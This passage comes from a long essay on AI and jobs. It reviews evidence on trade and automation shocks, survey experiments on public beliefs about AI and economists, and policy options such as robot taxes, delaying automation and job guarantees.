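In *The China Shock Revisited*, Bloom, Handley and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection. Using confidential census data on individual workplaces from 1997 to 2007, they find that new service jobs on average made up for the manufacturing jobs lost in exposed zones. About 40% of the manufacturing loss came from workplaces that stayed open but switched their main activity to activities such as research, management or wholesale trade. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the choice of industry codes, starting year and exposure measure, and accept that none of these choices is necessarily right or wrong.

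The averages combine very different places. In areas with many college graduates, such as large cities and much of the West Coast, service jobs more than replaced the lost manufacturing jobs. In areas with few graduates and many factories, including much of the Midwest and the South, service jobs barely made up for the losses.

These objections make it doubtful that trade with China reduced the total number of American jobs. They are much weaker evidence that the displaced workers recovered, because Bloom and colleagues count jobs and don't track individual workers. If a furniture company closes its factory and hires designers, its employment may not change, but few of its carpenters will become designers. Autor and colleagues found that manufacturers that expanded into services mostly did not re-employ the workers they had displaced.

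### What a layoff costs over a lifetime

Economists had evidence before the China shock that displaced workers could suffer lasting earnings losses. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) used Pennsylvania's administrative records to follow people who had worked for the same firm for at least six years and left when it was in trouble in the early 1980s. These workers' long-term losses averaged 25% of annual earnings. The losses varied only slightly with age and sex, and more with the local job market and the worker's former industry.

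In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to study men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs after several years with the same employer. Over the next 20 years, these men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if the national unemployment rate was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. These totals discount later losses by 5% a year. They are equivalent to pay that stays 11% lower for 20 years in the first case and about 22% lower in the second. For someone who earned $50,000 a year, the losses come to $70,000 and $140,000. Workers with this much seniority are a small part of all layoffs, and most people who are laid off lose less.

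Such studies may overstate the losses somewhat, because they often compare laid-off workers with people who kept steady jobs, and some workers would have lost their jobs even without a mass layoff. But the losses are far too large for this to fully explain them. In Washington State, people laid off during the recession that began in 2007 still earned 16% less than steadily employed workers five years later.

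### Right about the total, wrong about the time

A forecast can be right that a country will gain from trade but badly wrong about how fast its workers will recover. Suppose a country has 1,000 workers who each earn $50,000, and cheaper imports save each of them $500 a year, or $500,000 in all. Twenty workers lose their jobs and find others that pay 25% less, so together they lose $250,000 a year, and the country is still $250,000 a year better off. If those twenty return to their old pay after two years, each loses $25,000 in wages. If they take 20 years, each loses $250,000. The country gains every year in both cases, so an economist who checks only whether the country gained won't notice a mistake about how long recovery takes.

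Economists made that mistake because many of their models compared the economy before a change with the economy after everyone had adjusted. They assumed how quickly people would move or retrain, and their conclusion that the country gains didn't depend on that assumption being right. Estimates of America's total gain from trade with China are positive but small. However, Autor and colleagues found that standard trade models predicted only a quarter of the differences in income changes they observed between regions. Even with generous estimates of how much consumers saved, a substantial number of areas ended up with lower real incomes. Similarly, Davis and von Wachter found that a leading model of unemployment produced earnings losses only a quarter as large as the real ones.

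Much of the disagreement between workers and economists arises because economists look at national totals while workers look at their own working lives. Economists have mostly been right that a country finds other work for its people and grows richer in the long run. But the long run in these cases was ten to sixty years, compared with a career of about forty, and workers who lost their jobs have often been right that they would never have one as good again.

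### Why AI may not follow either pattern

Tractors could not do factory work and mechanical switches could not type letters, but AI can already do much of a typist's work. An essay published by the World Economic Forum (2015) had already argued that machines were beginning to replace human brains, after earlier ones had replaced backs and hands. Past recoveries are weak evidence about models in which AI does nearly all work, because no earlier technology came close to doing that.

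The earlier shocks were also small compared with what AI might do. Operators held about 2% of young women's jobs in their cities, and even Autor and colleagues' highest estimate of job losses from 2000 to 2007 amounts to about 1.5% of American jobs. The rest of the economy could absorb displaced workers partly because most of it was unaffected. If AI displaced workers in many large occupations at once, they would have fewer other jobs to move into.

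The speed of AI adoption could also make matters worse. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, describe how AT&T took nearly a century to fully replace its telephone operators with a technology that dated from the 1880s. It had to install new equipment exchange by exchange. Salesforce, by contrast, cut almost half its support staff within months, although few firms have moved that fast.

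There are also reasons to expect AI to do less lasting harm to workers than the China shock did. AI makes some workers more productive at their jobs, whereas mechanical switches could only replace telephone operators. Many of the people whose work AI can do are graduates in large cities, and Bloom and colleagues found that services grew fastest in places like these. But some of those services are office work that AI can also do, so this advantage may not last.

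The age pattern may differ as well. In the telephone and China cases, workers with established careers had the most trouble, and many young people started out in something else. With AI, the workers losing ground so far are young people in exposed occupations. If they are like the women who became secretaries instead of operators, they should soon find other jobs at similar pay.

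## Whether information changes what people believe

Explaining how an economy replaces lost jobs should reassure people who fear AI because they don't know how this happens, but not people who distrust economists or object to who benefits. Researchers have tested this, mostly on trade and robots, by giving some people facts, explanations or expert opinions and comparing their answers with other people's. Explanations changed more minds than telling people that experts agree, but neither closed the gap between what the public and economists believe.

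### Hearing that economists agree

In *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) put 19 policy questions to about 1,000 American households at a time and to a standing panel of 41 economists at leading universities, which the Clark Center later polled about AI. The share agreeing with a statement differed between the two groups by an average of 35 percentage points. The gap was only 5 points on school vouchers but 70 points on whether a gasoline tax would cut carbon emissions more cheaply than fuel standards for cars. Among Democrats who trusted markets, whose political outlook was closest to the economists', the average gap was 30 points.

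The gap between economists and the public tended to be widest where economists agreed most with one another. This is partly arithmetic, because if the public is evenly split on a question, the gap will be 50 points when economists are unanimous and zero when they are evenly split too. So the pattern doesn't show that people reject a view because experts share it.

Sapienza and Zingales told a separate sample that nearly all economic experts agreed with three statements. Support for the gasoline tax was 26% in that sample, compared with 23% among people who had not been told this. The share who thought Americans had gained from NAFTA, the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, was 51% instead of 46%. Agreement that stock prices are hard to predict was lower, at 43% instead of 55%. With samples of this size, a difference of about four points can arise by chance, so the tax result may be due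 to chance. The NAFTA result is probably real, but it closes only a ninth of the gap with economists. The comparison is also imperfect because the samples came from different survey waves and the wording changed slightly.

Many people who disagreed with the economists about the gasoline tax seemed to understand the economics. Seventy percent expected fuel standards to make cars more expensive. When people who preferred the standards heard that the government would promise to return the gasoline tax revenue through other tax cuts, only 17% changed their minds. Of the rest, 51% didn't trust the government to return the money and 14% didn't trust experts. The economists had assumed the government would return the money. The argument that a country gains from AI because the winners could compensate the losers depends on a similar promise.

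Economists and the public also read questions differently. Among economists, 92% agreed that the government's 2009 spending program had lowered unemployment, but only 53% agreed that its benefits would exceed its costs. Among the public, nearly the same share agreed with each statement, 46% and 43%. Someone who hears an economist say that AI won't raise unemployment may likewise think the economist means that AI will be good for workers.

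In *Economists and public opinion*, Johnston and Ballard (2016) told Americans what economists thought about five policy issues and found small to moderate changes in opinion. People changed their minds more when told that the consensus came from an ordinary sample of people than when told it came from economists. Opinions moved less on symbolic issues than on technical ones. On symbolic issues, people based their trust in economists partly on whether the economists agreed with them.

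AI may still be closer to a technical issue than a partisan one. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States, Germany and Italy and write that AI has not yet become strongly polarizing. However, the YouGov survey of Americans and Canadians had already found differences between parties. If those differences grow, economists will probably find it harder to persuade people.

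About ten years after the first study, researchers asked the same panel and 100 members of the public about ten newer statements. Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ* reports an average gap of 25 points between the two groups, and the gap was no smaller for people who said they knew a lot about economics. Among those with an opinion, 96% of economists and 51% of the public agreed that AI would substantially raise economic growth. But only 46% of the economists and 43% of the public gave an opinion. When those without an opinion are included, 44% of economists and 22% of the public agreed, which halves the gap. The public figures are also only rough because the sample was so small.

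### Explaining the gains, and who gets them

Telling people that experts agree gives them a conclusion without a reason. *Understanding of Trade* (Stantcheva 2023) tested the effect of giving people reasons. In 2019, 1,771 Americans watched either one of several videos about trade or none. One video explained how trade can make firms more productive and spread technology. Another explained that consumers and workers in exporting industries can gain while workers who compete with imports can lose, and that the government can help them with unemployment benefits and training. A third kind combined both explanations.

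In a second survey in late 2020, 2,148 people who had or wanted a job gave their views on trade policy. Some first answered questions about how trade affected the goods they bought, and others about whether it threatened their jobs. The table compares each group with people who saw no video or got no such questions. The figures for redistribution and belief in gains are in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary.

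| What people saw or considered | Support for freer trade | Support for redistribution | Belief that trade brings overall gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video on overall gains | +13 points | No clear change | No clear change |
| Video on who gains and loses | No change | +0.30 | No clear change |
| Video on both | No clear change | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| Questions about goods they buy | No clear change | No clear change | Not asked |
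| Questions about risks to their job | −7 points | No clear change | Not asked |

The 13-point rise suggests that many people had not given enough thought to the overall gains. But when viewers also learned who loses, the estimated rise was only 4 points, which could be due to chance. Some of the difference between the two videos could also be due to chance.

It is also unclear whether the first video worked by teaching people anything. Its viewers were no more likely than others to believe that trade brings overall gains, which most people in the survey already believed. The video may have reminded them of the gains just before they gave their views on policy. Viewers of the combined video came to believe more strongly in the gains, but they were not clearly more supportive of freer trade.

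The video on winners and losers increased support for redistribution without reducing support for trade. This fits the view that people who worry about who gains want help for the losers more than they want to stop the change. But viewers also heard that governments can help, which may have offset the effect of learning about the losses. People who believed that the right policies could compensate the losers supported free trade considerably more.

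Thinking about the goods they bought did not make people clearly more favorable to trade, and only 46% thought trade had lowered the prices they paid. Stantcheva also cites earlier experiments in which information about job losses reduced support for free trade, while information about lower prices had no effect. An economist who tells a support agent that AI will lower prices is using an argument that has already failed to persuade people about trade.

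### Facts about robots and forecasts about AI

Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, came closer to testing beliefs about AI. In early 2019 they surveyed 5,147 people in the United States and Germany who were working or looking for work. More than half expected digital technology to raise unemployment, and only about 10% expected it to reduce unemployment. Some participants then read that technology can create jobs as well as destroy them, and that a study of several countries had found no net job loss from robots.

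These participants worried 0.15 standard deviations less about rising unemployment, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of worry to about the 44th. The effect persisted in a follow-up survey. Another group read that robots had reduced the share of jobs held by low-skilled workers. This changed little, since about 90% of people already expected technology to affect workers unequally.

Giving people a fact and a reason corrected some of their excessive pessimism about robots, but it had no clear overall effect on the policies they wanted. People who were optimistic about technology then wanted less government intervention, neutral people wanted somewhat more, and pessimists did not change their views on it. The pessimists did worry less about national unemployment, but worries about inequality and their own jobs shifted mainly among people who were already less pessimistic. People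 can evidently accept that the total number of jobs will hold up and still fear losing their own. Participants could also believe the robot study and still expect AI to be different.

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment with 2,440 American adults, summarized in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions, from software engineering to nursing, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A fourth group read no forecast.

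Taken together, the forecasts made people somewhat more worried about technological unemployment, but earlier dates generally didn't worry them more than later ones. The forecasts did not change support for a basic income, limits on automation or retraining. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 date significantly raised worry on its own, and Menon and Zhang suggest that this date may have seemed more believable. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, so the study could easily have missed differences of five or six points.

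Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not measure whether people believed the experts or what they thought about AI's economic trade-offs, and that a single survey can't show how views change over time. The survey also dates from March 2024, before AI agents were in common use. People who doubted the 2026 date had a point, since American unemployment was still low in late 2026. The experiment suggests that people discount alarming forecasts as well as reassuring ones, because an earlier date should have frightened them more if they were simply inclined to believe bad news.

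Knowing more about AI may not be reassuring either. In a survey of more than 2,000 people, those who understood AI better were more afraid of losing their jobs (TU Darmstadt, *Those who understand AI better are more afraid of losing their jobs*, 2026). This is only a correlation, and people in exposed jobs have more reason to learn about AI. But if the fear came mainly from not understanding the technology, we would expect the opposite. Learning what AI can do may also make a person more worried, while learning how an economy adjusts to it may make them less worried.

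Some newer experiments give information to employers instead. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, by Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment in which 2,000 American and British managers watched videos about AI's effects on productivity or on jobs. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) tests how information about automation affects the hiring plans and financial expectations of German tax advisers. These studies matter because employers decide whom to hire, but they don't test why voters and economists disagree.

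### Whether people are right to discount economists

It can be reasonable to give little weight to what experts say. Suppose a worker thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will reduce total employment, and then hears economists say it won't. If economists would say this 80% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, the worker should lower that estimate to 20%. But if economists are so used to reassuring people that they would say it 60% of the time even when it was false, the estimate should fall only to 43%. Small changes of opinion in these experiments could therefore come from stubbornness or from a reasonable guess about how economists behave.

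Trade gives people a reason for that guess. Stantcheva cites a poll in which no economist on the Chicago panel disagreed that freer trade's long-run gains are much larger than any effects on employment. That may be true for the country as a whole, but some factory workers never recovered from the China shock. Breakthrough Institute's *Not To Be Trusted* argues that the consensus on trade damaged economists' standing far more than their public quarrels over government spending did. This is an interpretation, and the essay is wrong that trade produced the widest gap in Sapienza and Zingales' study. The gaps on the gasoline tax and on paying for federal health programs were wider.

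Most of the Clark Center's panel of economists were uncertain about AI's effect on unemployment, so there is no consensus for the public to reject. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, found that the panel agrees most on questions that economists have already studied extensively, and research on advanced AI is still young. Telling people that nearly all economists expect AI to leave unemployment unchanged would misinform them.

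Workers may also suspect that economists accept job losses more easily when their own jobs are safe. Competition from Chinese furniture factories didn't threaten tenured professors' jobs, but AI can now do some of an economist's work. The Indeed panel's growing concern about graduates could reflect this threat to economists' own jobs, but it could equally reflect new evidence. The suspicion is also unfair to the economists who spent decades documenting what happened to laid-off factory workers.

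### What a better experiment would test

The experiments give some support to the view that the public is mistaken. People overestimated how much robots had reduced total employment, and a short explanation made them less worried. But their worry fell only slightly, so this misconception can't explain most of it.

These studies can show whether people distinguish between the country's prospects and their own, as the pessimists in Arntz and colleagues' study apparently did. Testing whether economic models leave out something important requires evidence of what happens to workers, which no experiment on beliefs can provide.

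Stantcheva found that people who learned about winners and losers wanted more redistribution, which fits the view that the dispute is about who gains. Sapienza and Zingales' results suggest that distrust also matters, because a promise to share the gains persuades few people if they don't expect anyone to keep it.

None of these experiments directly compares the explanations in the case of AI. A better experiment would randomly assign people to five groups. The first would get no information. The second would see economists' forecasts, including how much economists disagree. The third would learn how savings from AI can pay for jobs elsewhere, and the fourth would learn what happened to workers displaced by earlier technology and trade. The fifth would be told about a legally guaranteed payment to anyone who loses a job to AI. Everyone would then forecast total employment and their own pay,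 and say which policies they supported.

If people are mistaken about how jobs arise, learning where the savings go should make them expect more jobs and worry less. If they mainly fear the years after a layoff, that explanation should improve their forecasts for the country but not for themselves. If they care most about who gains, the guaranteed payment should make them more willing to accept AI even if their forecasts stay the same. Researchers would need about 700 people in each group, or 3,500 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the robot experiment. They should also vary whether the information comes from economists, and survey the same people again a year later.

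## What people want governments to do

People who expect AI to take jobs can disagree about what their government should do. Some may want a law against the layoffs, while others may want firms to go ahead with them and share the savings. Which policy they prefer depends on how long they expect the damage to last and what they think people lose along with a job.

### Protecting, compensating and adapting

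Protective policies delay or prevent job loss, for example by limiting layoffs, restricting how firms use AI, taxing robots or slowing AI development. Compensating policies pay people who lose out, through unemployment insurance, a basic income or a public stake in AI companies. Adaptive policies, such as retraining, help workers change jobs.

People who expect a temporary shock have good reason to want insurance. In the earlier example of cheaper imports, 20 of 1,000 workers had to take jobs that paid $12,500 a year less. If they return to their old pay after two years, a fund could cover their whole loss by charging all 1,000 workers $250 each per year for those two years. Retraining also makes sense in this case if new jobs exist and workers lack only the skills for them.

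Insurance can't work if AI permanently replaces most people. If 500 of the 1,000 workers lost their jobs forever and the fund paid them half of their $50,000 salaries, the other 500 would have to give up half of their own pay. The money would have to come from taxes on the machines' owners, which could pay for a basic income, or from machines the public owns. In the earlier case where national income rose from 100 to 150 while workers' income fell from 60 to 45, owners received 105. A public fund that owned a seventh of the capital would earn 15, the same amount workers lost. Alaska has invested oil revenue in a public fund since the 1970s and pays its residents a yearly dividend.

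Money is less helpful to people who want to keep the work itself, like the third of workers in Jacobs's survey who mainly valued what they did in their jobs. They have reason to want limits on AI, or at least a delay long enough for them to finish their careers.

Some policies can serve more than one of these aims. A tax on robots protects jobs if it stops firms from buying robots, and it raises money for a basic income if they buy them anyway, but it can't do much of both. A job guarantee replaces lost income and keeps people in work.

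### Do people want insurance because they feel at risk?

Political scientists have often explained these demands with the risk-insurance model, in which new technology makes workers feel less secure, so they want the government to insure them. The University of St. Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) explains that the model implies that people with safe jobs will not support such policies.

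In 2019, Stefan Thewissen and David Rueda supported the model with surveys from across Europe. People in occupations with many routine tasks, which the machines of the time did best, favored redistribution more than other people did. But routine jobs differ from other jobs in many ways, so the surveys couldn't show that fear of machines was the reason.

The same year, Baobao Zhang tested this in experiments by telling some Americans about the risks of automation, either in general or for their own jobs. The information changed their beliefs about those risks but barely affected their views on policy.

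Later research found the same difference between surveys and experiments. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reviews this work. In most surveys, workers more exposed to new technology were more supportive of redistribution or unemployment benefits. Few surveys found them more supportive of retraining, the policy economists like best, and some found them less supportive. In an experiment by Aina Gallego and co-authors, published in 2022, information about technological risks raised support for slowing technology down but not for compensating the losers.

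Exposure to AI may also affect people differently from exposure to earlier machines. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* found that Western Europeans in occupations more exposed to AI were less supportive of redistribution and more supportive of mainstream right-wing parties. The paper attributes this to workers expecting AI to raise their income more than it endangers their jobs. If so, we can't use exposure scores to predict what workers want without also knowing whether they expect AI to help or replace them.

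### Watching AI do the job, and using it

In *What If You See It?* (2025), Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and co-authors showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. According to a summary in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), the videos raised support for restrictive policies, such as a tax on automation and regulation of AI, but not for classic redistribution.

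The risk-insurance model predicts that threatened workers will want better benefits. But benefits usually replace only part of a salary, and someone who still has a job may prefer a policy that would save it. People may also have held their views on redistribution for years, while AI policy is new enough that a video can influence what they think of it.

In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. Everyone did three tasks like those in an office job: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complex text. The researchers encouraged 504 people, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about their job prospects, AI and social policy.

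People in the ChatGPT group were no more likely to think that technology, or someone better at using it, would replace them. They were more likely to see AI as good for themselves and for society, and less likely to want government limits on it. Yet they supported more progressive social policies and placed themselves further to the political left.

Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these people expected to benefit from AI but thought it would hurt others, whom they wanted the government to help. Political scientists call this concern for society as a whole "sociotropic." The explanation is plausible, but the researchers had not registered it in advance. They had correctly predicted the change in social policy views, but expected it to come with more fear of job loss and a worse opinion of AI.

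With groups of this size, the experiment could easily have missed a rise in perceived risk smaller than about 0.17 standard deviations. The participants already had ChatGPT accounts at a time when most people had never used it, so they may have felt ahead of other workers. They also spent only about half an hour on the survey and used a much weaker AI than today's.

The two experiments suggest that fear for one's own job is neither necessary nor sufficient for wanting the government to provide insurance. Haslberger and colleagues' participants wanted more social policy without feeling at greater risk, while Anelli and co-authors' participants watched AI do their own work and didn't want more redistribution. The older surveys could still be right about the long run, because years in an insecure occupation may change a person's politics in a way that a short video can't. In Jacobs's British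 sample of 1,498 people, for example, older workers who mainly valued the company of others and feared that AI would replace them were somewhat more supportive of redistribution, though this is a correlation in one small group.

The experiments also moved views on restricting AI in opposite directions. One reason may be that people who used ChatGPT were still doing the job, with help, whereas people who watched the videos saw AI do it without them. If so, workers should become less supportive of restrictions when they are given AI as an assistant, and more supportive when AI agents replace their colleagues.

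### Slowing and regulating AI

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but job losses are only part of the reason. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that in late September, 64% of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a May poll by YouGov and The Economist, 71% said it was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Different organizations ran the polls, so the lower figure doesn't show that people have become less worried.

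More people want AI companies to slow development than to stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 47% wanted companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Quinnipiac also found 86% support for requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

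Quinnipiac's questions on pace and standards were about safety, and the poll followed public warnings about rogue AI agents. Of those polled, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Support for a slowdown in this poll therefore can't all be counted as support for saving jobs.

In an AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, but only about half said so about promoting innovation (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A truck driver from Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was job losses, including his own, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night.

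Fear for jobs may lead people to want restrictions on AI. In a March survey of 2,500 adults, CBS News (2026) found that people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely to want the government to restrict its use. But they may also be gloomy about AI in other ways, and that could be why they want restrictions. The expectation is also too common to identify a separate group of worried workers, since 65% of adults shared it in a May poll by CBS News (2026).

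Differences between age groups suggest that job fears aren't the main reason people want regulation. In Pew's June survey, adults under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to expect fewer jobs. But in a Fox News poll, 69% of voters under 30 considered regulating AI urgent, compared with 84% of those 65 and over.

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who had not read one of the study's political statements, 64% thought politicians should intervene on automation and AI. Everyone then wrote up to two arguments for or against intervention. In the whole sample, about 30% mentioned job losses, while 39% raised other objections, such as security risks, mistrust of AI companies or harm to humanity. Some of the statements had made people think of jobs, and without them the share mentioning job losses would have been about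 27%. Job losses were therefore a common reason to want intervention even before AI agents were widely used, though more people raised other objections.

### Choosing between safety and innovation

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and picked the better one, rather than simply saying whether they liked regulation. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This let the researchers measure how much each feature affected people's choices.

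People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and proposals that put innovation first about 44% of the time. This gap of 12 percentage points was about four times the effect of either of the other features. The preference for safety appeared in every country, although in China it was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

Each person judged proposals for AI in policing, warfare and the workplace, after reading about the benefits and risks in each area. The preference for safety was about equally strong in all three. People preferred governments to companies as regulators of policing and warfare, but had no clear preference for the workplace. This is surprising if workers want the state to protect them from their employers, but people were choosing only between ways of regulating AI. Those who don't mind companies setting rules for AI at work may still want the state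 to support people who are laid off.

People's occupations did not predict how much they supported regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg take this as a sign that concern about job losses is widespread. It could equally mean that the support has little to do with jobs. Seeing AI as risky did predict support, but the study did not separate the risk of losing a job from other risks.

The distinction will matter when governments set rules. Independent safety tests could satisfy someone who fears rogue agents, but the truck driver in Minnesota would gain little from them, because an AI that drives safely is the kind most likely to take his job. The two could support the same slowdown this year and disagree once the systems pass the tests.

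### Taxing robots

The standard argument against a robot tax comes from a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. They showed that, under certain conditions, a government should let firms produce as efficiently as they can and redistribute afterwards, rather than tax the machines they use. The result assumes the government has all the other taxes it needs, but in practice it can't easily tax the people who gain from automation without also taxing others who earn the same.

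A robot tax can help when workers earn more than they could elsewhere. In the earlier example, a firm gained $2,000 by replacing a $60,000 worker with software that cost $58,000, but the worker lost $15,000. A 10% tax on the software would raise its cost to $63,800, so the firm would keep the worker and the country would avoid a net loss of $13,000. If the software cost $30,000, the firm would still buy it and the government would collect $3,000.

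The same tax does harm if the worker could earn $60,000 elsewhere. Replacing the worker with software that costs $58,000 would then make the country $2,000 richer, and the tax would prevent that gain. A tax office cannot easily tell the two workers apart.

Economists who have calculated the best tax on robots tend to recommend a small or temporary one. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimated it at 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found that a government should tax robots while workers who trained for routine jobs are still in the labor force, and drop the tax once they have retired. Both studies were about earlier kinds of automation. If AI can also do the jobs that the next generation trains for, a temporary tax may not be enough.

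Existing taxes can also favor machines. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labor at more than 25%, but equipment and software at only about 5%. A worker who earns $60,000 costs the firm $64,590 including the employer's 7.65% payroll tax, so the firm will prefer software that costs $62,000, even though the worker is cheaper before tax. A robot tax would correct this, but a lower payroll tax would too, without requiring anyone to define a robot.

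Defining what to tax is a serious problem with AI, because a spreadsheet replaces clerks too, and the same language model can replace one support agent and help another. A tax on computing power would be easier to collect, but it would fall as heavily on medical research as on call centers, and firms could rent their computing abroad. The case for such a tax becomes stronger if AI takes over most work, because governments that now rely on taxing wages will need another source of money. The tax would then be meant to fund compensation, and a rate high enough to stop automation would raise very little.

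### Buying time

Firms have no reason to consider how long a laid-off worker will need to find another job. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi showed that firms can therefore automate too fast, even for a government that doesn't care about inequality. In their model, workers take time to change occupations and can't borrow enough to live on in the meantime, so slowing automation makes the economy work better.

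A delay also lets more of the job losses happen through retirement. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers, 4% of them leave every year for their own reasons, and AI will eventually do the work of 40,000. Employers save $20,000 a year on each job replaced, after paying for the AI. The table compares a quick change with a slow one.

| | AI arrives over 2 years | AI arrives over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
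| Jobs removed | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| People who leave anyway | 7,200 | 32,800 |
| Layoffs | 32,800 | 7,200 |
| Employers' savings over 10 years | $7.6 billion | $4.4 billion |

The delay prevents 25,600 layoffs and costs $3.2 billion in lost savings, or $125,000 for each layoff. Based on Davis and von Wachter's figures, a long-serving worker who earns $50,000 would lose between $70,000 and $140,000 from a mass layoff, depending on the state of the economy. In this example, the delay is worth its cost only if the layoffs would otherwise come in a bad recession. If AI saved $40,000 a job, the delay would cost $250,000 for each layoff it prevented, and the government could do better by letting firms automate and fully compensating the workers.

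That comparison assumes that the government would pay compensation, but the experiment on gasoline taxes suggested that many voters doubt such promises. Someone who doesn't expect compensation may reasonably prefer a delay even when it costs the country more. A delay also protects people who already have jobs while making it harder for others to find one. In the slow case, employers avoid most layoffs by hiring nobody for ten years, and young people in exposed occupations are already finding fewer jobs.

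If one country delays its use of AI, its firms may also lose customers to foreign firms that go ahead. This risk is greater for call centers and software firms than for hospitals and hairdressers, which face little foreign competition. Delay only postpones the same layoffs unless workers use the extra time to retrain or governments use it to prepare.

### Guaranteeing jobs

A job guarantee has an advantage over any kind of payment because it offers people work as well as money. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner studied a program in the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl that from 2020 offered a job to everyone who had been unemployed for a long time. Participants had higher incomes, more structure to their days and more social contact than similar people without the program. The study had only about 60 participants, but it suggests that guaranteed work can provide some of what people value in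 ordinary jobs.

A job guarantee can also help people who never use it. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar found that when the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh improved how it ran its rural job guarantee, poor households' incomes rose by more than a tenth. This was mostly because they earned more from private employers, who now had to compete with the public jobs.

The main difficulty with guaranteeing jobs to people who lose theirs to AI is deciding what the jobs should pay. A former programmer won't see the minimum wage as replacing a programmer's salary, but if the guarantee paid much more, people would leave useful private jobs to claim it. The guarantee would also be expensive. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study expected rapid AI progress to remove about 11 million people from the American labor force. Employing all of them at $40,000 each would cost $440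 billion a year, or about 1.4% of national output, before counting the value of what they produced.

Guaranteed jobs seem to do little to help people return to ordinary ones. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 studies of programs for the unemployed and found that public jobs did little for people's later employment. Training did more, though it took two or three years to show results. This supports the economists' preference for retraining, as long as there are ordinary jobs to train for. If AI did nearly everything more cheaply than people, training would not help them find work, and most guaranteed jobs would involve work that a machine could do for less. The guarantee would then amount to a basic income with a work requirement, which some people might still prefer.

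## How the gap affects politics

Voters' preferences become law only if politicians act on them, and politicians may not see AI as their voters do. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares surveys of 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents. Politicians most often thought technology makes workers more capable, and they favored long-term responses. Citizens were more likely to expect machines to replace workers, and they wanted protection from harm in the short term.

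The two groups still differed after the researchers adjusted for their backgrounds. Local experience may matter, since politicians were more skeptical of technology's benefits in communities that earlier automation had hit hard. American local officials seem more pessimistic than Canadian ones. In one survey, 48% expected AI to reduce jobs by 2050 and 17% expected it to increase them.

When national politicians discuss AI and work, they mostly propose encouraging AI. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find the 5,317 that connected AI with work, and checked a sample of its decisions by hand. Of the remedies in these speeches, 55.2% were investment in AI and support for adopting it, 21.8% were regulation or restriction, 20.6% were training, and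 2.3% were compensation.

Parliaments discuss protecting jobs even less often than regulation's 21.8% share of remedies suggests. In a rough sorting by topic, more than a third of the talk about regulation concerned copyright and the creative industries, while only 27.2%, or about 6% of all remedies (0.218 × 0.272), concerned safeguards against displacement. Yet lost jobs and incomes made up 53.1% of what speakers said about AI's threats to work.

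Parties disagree mainly about what AI will do. Among speeches that took a clear view of AI and work, about nine in ten by radical-left parties, such as Germany's Die Linke, described a threat. Radical-right parties, like conservatives, mostly described an opportunity, even though earlier research found that workers at risk from automation were more likely to vote for the radical right. Only about 0.6% of all speeches in early 2026 dealt with AI and work, so a party could still change its position without contradicting much of what it had said.

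### Why warnings about AI may not mobilize people

Politicians may also be cautious because speeches about AI do little to get people to act. Battiston and colleagues tested this in their late-2024 survey of Americans, Germans and Italians. About 3,300 of the 11,418 participants read no political statement, and the rest read one of three from an invented politician. The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one called the future uncertain and promised both.

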